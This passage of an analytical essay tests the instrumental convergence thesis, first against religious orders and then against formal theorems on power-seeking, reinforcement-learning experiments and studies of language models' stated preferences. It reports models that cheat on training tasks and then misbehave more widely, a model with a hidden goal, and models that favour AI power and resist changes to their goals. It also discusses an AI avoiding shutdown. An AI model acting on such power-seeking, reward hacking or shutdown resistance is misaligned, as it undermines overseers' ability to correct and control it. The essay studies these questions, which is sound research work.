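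Other codes have different rules. The Pali code, which Buddhists in Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia follow, has monks get rid of the money. A third code lets lay servants and lay believers lend it on the monks' behalf. So monks with very similar vows, and presumably the same human drives, disagreed about whether to use an obviously useful means. This counts slightly against the pursuit claim.

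Gernet also describes a Parthian merchant who was trading along the Yangtze in the early sixth century with two boats full of treasure. He converted to Buddhism and sank one of the boats to free himself from his attachments. Before he could sink the other, some monks begged him to spend the rest on pious works. Sinking the treasure served the merchant's aim of ridding himself of greed as well as any other way of giving it up, but the monks wanted temples and alms, which cost money.

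The clearest example of wealth that served a creed is the Inexhaustible Treasury. A Buddhist sect called the School of the Three Stages ran this fund in Chang'an, the Chinese capital, in the seventh century. Donors brought cartloads of money and silk. The monks divided the donations into three parts, for restoring monasteries throughout the empire, feeding the hungry and holding religious services. Gernet argues that the fund existed to redistribute wealth, not to accumulate it. But in 713 Emperor Xuanzong called it fraudulent, banned donations and ordered officials to take it over.

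Much of the monasteries' wealth came from voluntary gifts. Education About Asia explains that Buddhists called the monastic community a "field of merit" because they believed that gifts to it earned the giver more merit than any other act. The monks who received the most were often those who wanted the least. Gernet mentions a monk named Shencou (744–817), whose ascetic life brought him large amounts of alms, which he paid straight into his monastery's lending fund. Renouncing wealth attracted gifts only because the donors had ordinary hopes for themselves and their families.

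Officials often treated monasteries much like other rich landowners. In 764, officials asked the emperor to destroy more than seventy water mills near the capital, which belonged to princes, princesses and monasteries, because the mills diverted water from irrigation canals and silted them up. The most severe measures came between 843 and 845, when the government closed most monasteries, confiscated their land and melted down statues for coin. According to a memorial from the time, the government returned more than 410,000 monks, nuns and slaves to the tax rolls. Gernet thinks officials objected mainly to the expense, the lost revenue and the threat to order, and disagreed little with Buddhist moral teaching.

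The list of mill owners from 764 is close to the kind of evidence that would support the argument from history, since monks and princes both owned mills despite professing opposite attitudes to wealth. But many Chinese monks had given up rather little. They could own property, and emperors sometimes rewarded the best debaters with clothes and valuables. After the government began selling ordination certificates in 756, well-to-do peasants bought them to avoid taxes.

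A review of Gernet's *Buddhism in Chinese Society* warns that he relies mostly on texts by scholars and officials outside Buddhism and stays close to their critical view. This casts more doubt on his remarks about greedy monks than on the mill rents, which come from the monasteries' own accounts.

### The Shakers

The Shakers gave up sex, marriage and private property, and they refused to fight in wars. Married couples who joined then lived as brother and sister. The sect formed around Ann Lee, who sailed from England to New York with eight followers in 1774, and it eventually had several thousand members in villages from Maine to Kentucky.

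The Shakers' reputation as inventors is partly legend. Popular accounts credit the circular saw to Tabitha Babbitt, a Shaker in Massachusetts, who supposedly thought of it in about 1810 while watching two men waste half their effort on a two-handed saw. But Samuel Miller of Southampton had already mentioned a circular saw in an English patent of 1777. Babbitt may have had the idea independently, though she never patented it. The claim that Shakers invented the clothes peg is just as doubtful. Shaker tradition credits Theodore Bates with the flat broom in 1798. This is more plausible, because Shakers made and sold brooms in large numbers.

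The Shakers' patents are firmer evidence. One from 1852 covers a metal ball joint for the back legs of a chair, which let people lean back without damaging the floor. Another, from 1858, covers a large washing machine that the Shakers of Canterbury, New Hampshire, sold to hotels. Shakers also sold garden seeds, medicinal herbs and chairs on a large scale, and in the twentieth century they bought cars and installed electric light.

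Lee's followers later remembered her telling them to work as if they had a thousand years to live and as if they might die tomorrow, which helps explain why Shaker chairs are so well made. The Shakers sold the chairs because a village needed cash for whatever it could not make. The washing machine was useful because a Shaker household could have dozens of people's laundry to do. These are good examples of instrumental reasoning, but they served ends that nearly everyone wants, such as food, clean clothes and a warm building.

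The Shakers had no use for weapons, although many of their neighbours owned them. They were pacifists and could mostly count on American law to protect them. They did want washing machines, as their neighbours did, which suggests that rivalry and fear explain much more of the demand for weapons than of the demand for household machinery.

Shakers had no children, so the sect could continue only by recruiting adults and raising other people's children. In the second half of the nineteenth century, it attracted fewer converts, many of the children it had raised left, and factories undersold its goods. By the 2020s only a few Shakers remained, in Maine. They could have tried to save the sect by allowing marriage. Bostrom's list of convergent means includes both self-preservation and keeping one's final goals. The Shakers could not fully have both, so they kept their goal and let the sect shrink.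 However, a sect is not a single agent, and its members took ordinary care of their own health.

### Which communities survive

Historians can study these groups because they lasted, and they may have lasted because they acquired resources. Suppose 100 communities are founded on a principle of poverty, and only 20 of them acquire mills and land. Suppose also that 10 of those 20 survive for two centuries, but only 4 of the other 80 do. A historian who looked only at the 14 survivors would find that 71 per cent of them had acquired mills and land, although only 20 per cent of the original communities had.

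There is good evidence that a community's rules are related to how long it lasts. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler studied 83 nineteenth-century American communes and counted the sacrifices each demanded, such as giving up alcohol, meat or private property. Religious communes lasted longer than secular ones, and the religious communes that demanded more lasted longer than those that demanded less. In secular communes, sacrifices made no clear difference. This partly supports the theory they set out to test, that demanding rules discourage people who would live off others' work.

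They did not test whether communes with more land or better machines outlived the others, so the worry about resources remains a reasonable guess. Their result suggests that the surviving communes are also unusually strict. That would make them better evidence in one way, because their members probably meant what they professed. But strict communes may become rich, since people who work hard and consume little soon have savings to invest.

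Some acquisition needs no special explanation, because any order needs food and protection from robbery, whatever it believes. An order that gave away its last field would have to beg from neighbours who had kept theirs. Anything an order acquired beyond these needs is more interesting, but it is also what the order's own reformers were most likely to condemn.

### Wealth that defeated the purpose

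An order that grows rich may be using wealth to serve its goal, or it may be neglecting that goal, as reformers often thought. The Cistercians began as critics of the Benedictines, but by about 1190 their General Chapter, a yearly meeting of abbots, was banning further land purchases, partly to restrain greed and partly to answer outsiders who accused the order of it. In the 1660s, Armand de Rancé made life much harsher at the Cistercian abbey of La Trappe, from which the Trappists take their name. Gernet argues that in China under the Tang dynasty (618–907), greed spread among monks and wealthy lay followers and undermined the Buddhist movement by isolating the social classes from one another.

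Reformers are biased witnesses, and Chinese officials had an obvious interest in finding that monks were greedy. The abbots of the General Chapter are more believable because they had little reason to invent a charge against their own order. If they thought their monasteries had bought more land than a life of prayer required, then some of the purchases were made for another reason, most likely the ordinary human desire for more.

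The reforms slightly favour the convergence thesis, though they are evidence about protecting goals rather than acquiring wealth. Monks who valued poverty saw that wealth was changing what their order wanted, and they acted to protect its original goal. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and expects agents to pursue it. The monks still had human motives, but fear of death and desire for luxury cannot easily explain why they would make their own lives harder.

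### How much each order adds

The orders have two advantages over ordinary states as evidence for convergence on technology. They faced much less military rivalry, and their members had weakened, or at least restrained, some of the drives that made the agreement between states unsurprising. The Cistercians perhaps justify reducing q by 0.01 to 0.02, since they seem to have been sincere and may have used water power to make time for prayer. The Shakers justify about the same reduction, since they were also sincere and their patents show that they invented things, though mostly for everyday purposes. The Chinese monasteries left the clearest record of reasoning from a religious end to a financial means, but so many of their members had kept ordinary ambitions that the monasteries justify a reduction of 0.01 at most.

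Together these reductions would lower q from 0.65–0.75 to 0.60–0.73. Someone who began with a 50 per cent belief in the convergence thesis could then reach at most 58 to 63 per cent, instead of 57 to 61. These figures are guesses, and the three cases overlap, since all involve celibate communities that farmed, prayed and sold things to outsiders.

### Renouncing a drive and lacking one

A rule against something is usually a sign that people want it. Monks would need protection from gold only if it might tempt them. A monk who fasts is still hungry, and even a child whose parents gave him to a monastery at six had already spent six years wanting food, warmth and attention. A drive that loses one outlet may also find another. For example, a monk who owns nothing can take pride in being the most austere monk in the province.

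Like the martyr Perpetua, many monks and nuns expected to gain by giving up wealth, family and rank. Cistercians hoped for eternal life, and many Buddhists hoped for an end to suffering or at least a better rebirth.

Whether a religious order becomes rich or stays poor tells us little about what an agent that only wants to count sand would do. Such orders are not a halfway case between kingdoms and that agent, because monks feel a desire for wealth that the agent lacks and also live under a prohibition against it. The founders of the Cistercians thought that riches endangered the soul, whereas the agent would accept riches if they helped it count sand. If an order becomes rich, either its members found wealth too useful to refuse or they gave in to the old desire. If it stays poor, the prohibition may be the reason, and an agent without one might have behaved quite differently.

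People born with congenital insensitivity to pain can break a bone or burn a hand without feeling it. Many injure themselves badly as children, and their parents have to teach them to check their bodies for wounds. An adult who has learned to do this protects his body for instrumental reasons, without the pain that makes other people do it. That is closer to what the convergence thesis describes than anything a monk does, but he learned it from people who feel pain, and he still has all the other usual reasons to want to stay alive.

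## Asking whether AI without evolved drives would still converge

Human history supports the convergence thesis only weakly, but that is not evidence against the thesis. Ruling out one cause of a behaviour doesn't show whether another cause would produce it. Several well-known critics of AI risk go further and argue that because AI systems have no evolved drives, they will not seek power or try to survive.

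### The argument from missing drives

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They compare intelligence to horns or sharp claws, which help an animal dominate others but do not make it want to. People are used to seeing intelligence and a survival instinct together because natural selection gave animals both. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". Zador and LeCun also point to Asian elephants, which are intelligent too. The females live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. This suggests to them that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

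Steven Pinker had argued much the same in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He wrote that being clever is not the same as wanting something, and that people confuse the two because human intelligence came from natural selection, a competitive process.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026), expects AI systems to develop instincts for self-preservation only if people let them evolve through blind natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thinks the race between AI developers already amounts to such selection. Boudry and a co-author reply that it looks more like the domestication of animals, because people decide which systems to keep, and they prefer the friendly and obedient ones.

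These critics are right that intelligence does not bring ambition with it, and one of Bostrom's own premises, the orthogonality thesis, is almost the same claim. But elephants evolved, so they are as poor a guide to machines as the superpowers are. Domestication shows that selection can make an animal friendlier, but it cannot show whether a tame machine would protect itself. Dogs still run from a fire after thousands of years of breeding for obedience because they inherited that instinct from wolves, and AI systems have no wild ancestors.

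To reach their conclusion, the critics would have to show that only an evolved drive could lead an agent to protect itself or gather resources.

### The robot that fetches coffee

In *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page of the online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a counterexample popularised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot that has to cross a street to fetch coffee does not roll out in front of a truck, because a wrecked robot can't fetch coffee. It needs no fear of death to work this out. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that survival instincts are only one way of avoiding death while pursuing other goals, and that a machine without them would have to avoid it in another way.

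A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to protect itself, since it can't deliver the coffee if it is destroyed. This one case is enough to refute the claim that only an instinct could make a machine protect itself, but it doesn't show how much the machine would do to survive. The robot's reason to survive ends when the coffee arrives, and that reason would be weaker if a second robot could fetch the coffee instead. Bostrom makes a similar point about software, which may have little reason to preserve any particular copy of itself if it can make duplicates or move to another body.

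Errands like this one give even less support to the idea that AI systems would converge on developing technology. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. The agent has a reason to look both ways before crossing the road, but no reason to develop advanced technology, because that would delay the milk.

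In *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of the companion, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence would push its technology to the limits of physics whatever it wanted, much as drivers with different destinations all stop for fuel. They assume that at least some of its preferences would be open-ended, so that more resources could always satisfy them better. Bostrom thinks even a limited goal might be enough, because an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck its count, as long as checking used up nothing it cared about. Gallow's milk carrier cares about time, which every extra check would use up.

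Carlsmith's more general argument rests on the usefulness of power rather than on human behavior, so the critics' point that machines have a different evolutionary history doesn't weaken it. That point is a good objection to the argument from history, which infers what machines would do from what people have done.

Carlsmith also grants that the critics could make a stronger argument. Evolution had no goal of producing creatures that don't seek power, and it often favored those that do. Developers can make this a goal, so it may not be very hard to train capable planning systems not to seek power in unintended ways. This is close to Boudry's point about domestication. But it is a prediction about how well training will work, and a machine's lack of evolved drives does little to support it. Carlsmith adds that some training methods resemble evolution, such as the league of competing programs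 that DeepMind used to train AlphaStar to play the video game StarCraft II.

People usually gather far more resources than they need to live, largely because wealth brings status, mates, friends and influence. Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to infer that a superintelligence without these social motives would stop once it had enough computers to run its own mind. Self-replicating spacecraft would make matter and energy easy to collect. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use resources from elsewhere to defend that region or to calculate how best to arrange it.

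The objection from shared drives also applies to restraint. If people build palaces because they want status, an agent that doesn't want status has one less reason to build them, but that doesn't give it a reason to stop. Bostrom's own prediction depends on the agent having technology that lets it expand using few resources, and having no strong rivals. He accepts that for agents without such technology, expansion may often not be worth the resources it takes.

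The critics give good reasons to doubt that a machine would want power for its own sake or fear death as people do. The replies show that it could still want power and survival as means to other goals. Neither side says how often that would happen. Answering that would require looking across many possible goals.

### A goal drawn at random

Suppose an agent can end up with one of four outcomes. Without a tool, it can reach only the first. With the tool, it can choose any of the other three but can no longer reach the first. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so we treat all 24 ways of ranking the four outcomes as equally probable. The agent prefers the tool whenever its favourite outcome is one of the three, which happens in 18 of the 24 rankings, or 75 per cent.

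Nothing in this example depends on fear, hunger or pride, so it shows how convergence could arise without evolved drives. But it assumes that the tool is free and always works. To drop those assumptions we need to know how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another, as well as its ranking. Suppose the agent's value for each outcome is a number drawn evenly and independently between 0 and 1. Making the tool costs c on the same scale, and the tool works with probability p. If it fails, the agent gets something worth 0. The agent then prefers the tool if p times the value of the best of the three outcomes, minus c, is greater than the value of the first outcome. For any c up to p, the probability of this is

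3p/4 − c + c⁴/(4p³).

| | No cost | Cost of 0.1 | Cost of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool always works | 75% | 65% | 50% |
| Works 80% of the time | 60% | 50% | 35% |
| Works half the time | 38% | 28% | 13% |

If the tool carries a penalty of a quarter of the scale, the chance that the agent prefers it falls to 50 per cent, even if the tool never fails. If the tool fails one time in five, a penalty of 0.1 has the same effect. The chance also depends on how bad failure is. If a broken tool merely left the agent with the first outcome, the chance at a penalty of 0.1 and 80 per cent reliability would be about 63 per cent instead of 50.

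Another kind of uncertainty removes the preference for the tool, even if the tool is free. Suppose the tool produces one of the three outcomes at random, with equal probability, and the agent cannot choose which. The agent then compares the value of the first outcome with the average value of the other three. By symmetry, either is equally likely to be higher, so the agent prefers the tool only 50 per cent of the time. The original figure was 75 per cent because the agent could choose among the three outcomes later. Having more possible outcomes would not have been enough without that choice.

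Human history shows that some technologies, such as metal, writing and engines, have many uses and so widen later choices. This helps us estimate how many outcomes a tool makes possible, but not how an artificial agent would rank those outcomes.

### What Turner and colleagues prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) generalises the 75 per cent example using Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it. The agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so an agent with γ near 1 is very patient. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible.

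They define the power of a state s as

((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the most reward, after discounting, that the agent could collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite for patient agents. If rewards are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

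Turner and colleagues also need to define "most" goals, because there are infinitely many reward functions. They take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. They say an action tends to be optimal, compared with an alternative, if at least as many of these reassignments favour it as favour the alternative, whichever reward function they start from. In the example with four outcomes, the reassignments are the 24 rankings.

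Suppose the agent can go left or right, and the right side contains a copy of everything on the left plus one more place to stay. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies on the right produces a function that makes going right strictly better. Every reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so right is favoured at least as often as left, and sometimes more often because of the extra place.

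This proof works for any discount rate, but few real environments contain such copies. Turner and colleagues prove a more widely applicable result for agents that maximize only their average reward over unlimited time. Such agents tend to end up in larger sets of states that they can keep visiting. A shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so for most reassignments the best policy avoids it. In Pac-Man, for example, a player that runs into a ghost reaches one final screen, while one that stays alive can reach thousands of other situations. Avoiding the ghost therefore tends to be optimal, even though most of the reward functions don't resemble the game's real scoring.

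Turner and colleagues cite Zador and LeCun among those who think that worries about power-seeking come from treating machines like people, and the proofs are a good answer to that charge. They also state the proofs' limits. The proofs cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal at hard tasks. The result about average reward concerns where agents end up, not how they get there, and in one of their examples seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They only conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others. The proofs imply a preference for technology only where a tool leads to the larger set of options.

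### Gallow on technological innovation

Gallow applies decision theory to the means on Bostrom's list and finds less convergence. He represents an agent's desires by giving a number to every way the world might turn out, and draws the numbers at random under three conditions. Every world has the same expected value, values above that average are as likely as values equally far below it, and each world's value is independent of the others. He also lets the agent care about how it reaches a result. For example, an agent that counts sand might dislike stopping to build a counting machine, even if the machine would help.

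Gallow proves that in a single choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one, however complicated their effects. This matches the version of the tool example in which the agent could not choose the result. But he also finds three biases.

The agent is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. An act with many possible results has an expected value close to the average, because good and bad results cancel out, while an act with one certain result can be very good or very bad. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best of three or more options, and also more likely to be the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent, with the highest probability for the act that leaves the least to chance.

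The agent also tends to keep its present desires, at least in many simple decisions, because a future self with other desires might choose something the agent doesn't want now. Gallow finds this the most plausible of Bostrom's five means.

He also finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later. Suppose an agent sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. It takes the first prize only if it prefers that prize to all the later ones. If its ranking of five prizes is random, it will wait on the first day 80 per cent of the time. The same reasoning gave 75 per cent for the tool.

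Gallow concludes that we should think the agent no more likely than not to make choices that promote any of technological innovation, survival, cognitive enhancement or resources. He suggests that innovation may even be slightly less likely than not, because nobody can fully predict its results and the agent is biased against leaving things to chance. He also denies that a preference for having later choices amounts to a preference for survival. For example, an agent might choose between a safe option that ends the game and Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it is still alive. More of its possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent that picks a plan in advance and sticks to it will probably play.

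Gallow's result is compatible with the figure of 75 per cent, because he allows extra probability for a tool that gives the agent more options. He does not assume that technology usually does this, and he says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face. If metal, writing and engines are typical, the third bias he describes would favour technology more often than his verdict suggests, though the resources needed to develop it and the risks of doing so could still cancel that out.

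Gallow's condition that the value of one world tells us nothing about the value of another also matters a great deal. Under this condition, an agent's liking for a world with a million paperclips doesn't tell us whether it would like a world with a million and one. Nearly all goals drawn this way have no pattern. In Bostrom's examples, such as counting sand or calculating pi, the agent wants more of one thing, and more energy would help it in a great many situations. So Gallow's result may hold for strictly arbitrary goals and still underestimate convergence among simple goals that merely seem strange to people.

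### Tarsney on near-absolute power

Tarsney drops that condition. He assumes only that a random agent is as likely to give a high value to one outcome as to another, that any pattern of values is possible, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. He measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can choose from, where a lottery gives each outcome some probability. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it widens the range in every direction, as extra money, energy or computing power might, the agent will choose it with probability 1, and will also accept a small enough risk to get there.

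Few real choices are this simple, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome and leave the other three equally probable. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It prefers the first position, where it can eliminate the bad outcome and get an expected value of 1, compared with 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It prefers the second position, where its expected value is 1/2, compared with 1/3 in the first. Ranking either position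 as more powerful would therefore fail to predict one of these choices.

The difficulty matters less when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power could bring about the outcome it most prefers, so no other position can be better for it. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the probabilities of the outcomes an agent can choose between change the value of its options only a little.

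Suppose an agent values four outcomes at 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. If it leaves matters to chance, each outcome is equally probable, so its expected value is 0.45. If it tries for absolute power, it gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so it should try whenever its chance of success is above 45 per cent. But if it could expect 0.95 without trying, it would need a chance above 95 per cent. Tarsney makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good and for agents that would lose a lot by seeking power. He thinks convergence may predict fairly little about future AI systems if even the strongest have no realistic chance of anything like absolute power.

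He also points out that one agent's power doesn't have to come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept whatever the others suggest, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict begins when they want different things and won't give way.

### Which goals are probable

One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues is that they do not show that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. The theorems mainly concern agents that avoid shutdown, which would explain why people could not stop an AI already trying to take over, but not why it would try. An agent that wants to save the whales also does better with more options.

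In another objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move freely and do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of everywhere else the agent could go, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either developers could make AI safe by building a Dreamland, or the agent would realise that Dreamland's states are all much the same. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, but notes that it undermines the counting of states on which the theorem depends.

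The tool example has the same weakness. Suppose someone divides the first outcome, which needs no tool, into nine trivially different versions that the agent can choose between. Three of the 12 outcomes now need the tool, so the probability that a random agent prefers the tool falls from 75 to 25 per cent, although the agent's real options have hardly changed. One could respond by counting outcomes separately only when some plausible goal would distinguish them, but that requires a view about which goals are plausible.

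Thorstad's last objection is that real agents' goals do not come from shuffling a list of values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but he could hardly have turned out that way by accident. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more shuffled versions of him that would commit crimes, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous. He thinks the same applies to a superintelligence with a reasonable, though imperfect, capacity to learn values.

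This is a convincing reason not to treat a count of shuffled values as a probability. It is less reassuring about AI, because Thorstad's own values come from a human brain and upbringing, and we don't yet know how well training can substitute for either. Turner and colleagues partly agree with him. They acknowledge that some reassignments may be more probable than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but they suspect it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

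The assumed distribution of goals can easily matter more than the theorems. Suppose an agent can reach four outcomes, three of which need a tool. If it ranks them at random, it prefers the tool 75 per cent of the time. If developers succeed 60 per cent of the time in making it prefer the outcome that needs no tool, and its ranking is otherwise random, that figure falls to 30 per cent (0.4 × 75). If they instead make it prefer one of the tool's outcomes half the time, the figure rises to about 88 per cent.

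We can't derive this distribution from human history. Studying more societies would give us a better estimate of what people want, but not of how often a training process would produce an agent that wants to count sand. We can't derive it from mathematics either. Treating all outcomes alike is a way to represent ignorance about an agent's goals, and Tarsney says he has given no reason to think that real AI systems will have random goals.

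*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by treating people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent, whatever its goal. It replies to Gallow that the direction of the incentive then follows without any distribution over goals. But it concedes that knowing an incentive's direction without its size isn't enough to predict what agents will do. This is a large concession, because the pursuit claim is such a prediction.

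### Agents that learned without human data

Researchers can also build agents that lack evolved drives and see whether they use tools. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had simulated agents play hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and ramps. The agents learned by trial and error over many millions of games, without recordings of people to copy.

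The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. After that, the hiders gained a point at each step if they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the opposite. Agents also lost points for straying too far from the playing area, and they got no points for touching a box or a ramp.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. Then the hiders learned to push boxes together into a shelter and lock them in place. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps away first. Later, the seekers found that they could climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers had not expected. The hiders then learned to lock every box before the seekers could move.

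Two teams with opposed goals therefore came to want the same objects, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, but the teams had no fear of death or interest in status. This is strong evidence that agents can come to use tools without evolved drives, but much weaker evidence that agents with arbitrary goals would seek technology. The experiment kept the other shared cause, rivalry, because one team's gain was always the other's loss. Both goals were also about who could see whom, in a world that the researchers had filled with things to hide behind and climb on. Any learning method that worked would probably have found a use for boxes there, whether or not the convergence thesis is true.

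A more recent experiment removed the rivalry. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, describes Dreamer, a program that learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data. To reach a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to dig stone for a better one, and then smelt iron for a third. Hafner and colleagues rewarded Dreamer the first time it obtained each of 12 items along the way, including all three pickaxes, and added small rewards for gaining health and small penalties for losing it. The result therefore cannot show that Dreamer would have sought tools or safety only as a means to getting diamonds.

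Researchers could better test the pursuit claim by putting many agents in the same simulated world and giving each a goal drawn at random from a long list. They would give no reward for tools, make them require time and resources to build, and count how many agents built them anyway.

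## Checking whether current AI systems inherit human motives

The agents that played hide-and-seek learned without recordings of people, but the AI systems most people use learned largely from human writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of books, articles and web pages. If these models pick up human motives along with human language, their goals aren't arbitrary.

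Bostrom considered a more direct case, in which engineers copy a human brain into software. If the copy were detailed enough, it might inherit that person's motives and keep some of them even after becoming superintelligent. He warned that copying, running or enhancing the mind could easily corrupt its goals. A language model copies people much less closely, since it learns from what millions of them chose to write, without access to their brains.

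Inherited human motives and usefulness to the model's goal often predict the same behavior. For example, a model might resist being switched off because it inherited the human fear of death or because it has a job to finish. The predictions differ when a strategy such as avoiding shutdown wouldn't help with the model's goal, or when the model shows a human habit that doesn't help anyone.

### How training could pass on motives

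Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting text well requires some model of the people in it. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the language model has to represent David's ambition and his loyalty to Linda. After pretraining, it can play many such characters.

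In the second stage, post-training, developers use sample conversations and reinforcement learning to make the model answer as one helpful character, the Assistant. On this account, the Assistant's motives come mostly from characters the model had already learned. *The persona selection model*, which Marks and his co-authors wrote for Anthropic, the maker of Claude, even says that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that was not human-like.

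Some of the evidence that AI systems inherit human motives concerns only how they talk. When asked why humans crave sugar, one Claude model wrote about "our ancestors". Another, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a blazer and a red tie. Talking like a person doesn't show that a model wants what people want. Studies of models' internal workings are more persuasive. In a version of GPT-4o that had learned to misbehave, researchers found an internal feature that strongly controlled the misbehavior and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text.

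Models also inherit what people have written about machines. When researchers started a private thought for Claude Opus 4 about hiding its secret goal, the model completed it with "making paperclips", the standard example in writing about AI risk. This makes it harder to test the convergence thesis on language models, because a model that seeks power may have worked out that power is useful, or it may be repeating a scenario from science fiction or Bostrom.

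Reinforcement learning could strengthen inherited motives, weaken them or replace them. Hadshar cites early experiments in which models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback were more likely to say that they wanted power and wanted to avoid shutdown. But programs have also learned to play chess and Go better than any person without seeing a human game, so whatever they pursue cannot come from human examples. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goals that were not learned from people. They had not noticed Claude-like assistants becoming less human-like during 2025, when post-training grew a lot, but they had not measured this.

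The effect of rewards can also depend on what a model learned from text. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers in which a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks began to misbehave in other ways. The wider misbehavior disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad. So the model learned to cheat from the reward, but its other misbehavior apparently came from human ideas about people who cheat.

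### The preferences that models state

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes were short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any preference for the first one. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and chose these numbers so that the following formula matched the answers as closely as possible:

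P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Φ converts a score into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50 per cent and 1 becomes 84 per cent. If x has an average utility one point higher than y, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula described larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples were circular, with the model preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This suggests that the answers reflect something more stable than noise, though it doesn't show where the preferences came from.

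More capable models also had more similar preferences, even when different companies had made them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because they learned from much of the same text. If so, this is a case of Galton's problem, and the agreement is weak evidence of convergence because the 23 models count as far fewer than 23 independent cases.

The results on power are mixed. Most models moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI power without force, and this preference did not change with capability. More capable models disliked coercive power more strongly, although a few capable ones still favoured it. An agent that valued power only as a means would not object to force itself, so this dislike fits inherited human scruples or post-training better than purely instrumental reasoning. More capable models also objected more to futures in which their own preferences had changed.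 Bostrom's idea of goal-content integrity predicts this, but people often dislike the idea of losing their values too, so the models could have inherited the objection.

The clearest sign that a model has inherited human motives is a human habit that doesn't help it achieve its goals. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after one to 60 months. Among models that gave consistent answers, the larger ones increasingly discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to. For example, suppose someone divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. He prefers $1,000 now to $1,050 in a month, because the later sum is worth only $955 to him today. Offered the same sums in 12 and 13 months, he prefers to wait for the larger one. After 12 months, he will prefer the $1,000, although nothing else has changed. Learning from people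 would explain why a model discounts this way, since an agent working efficiently towards a fixed goal has no obvious reason to.

The study gave the models no goals or orders, so neither could explain their preferences. But the design could not separate imitation of humans from a model's own reasoning about what is useful, because all 23 models had learned from human text. It also relied mostly on stated preferences, and models might act differently when a choice has consequences.

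### Agents that can run out of energy

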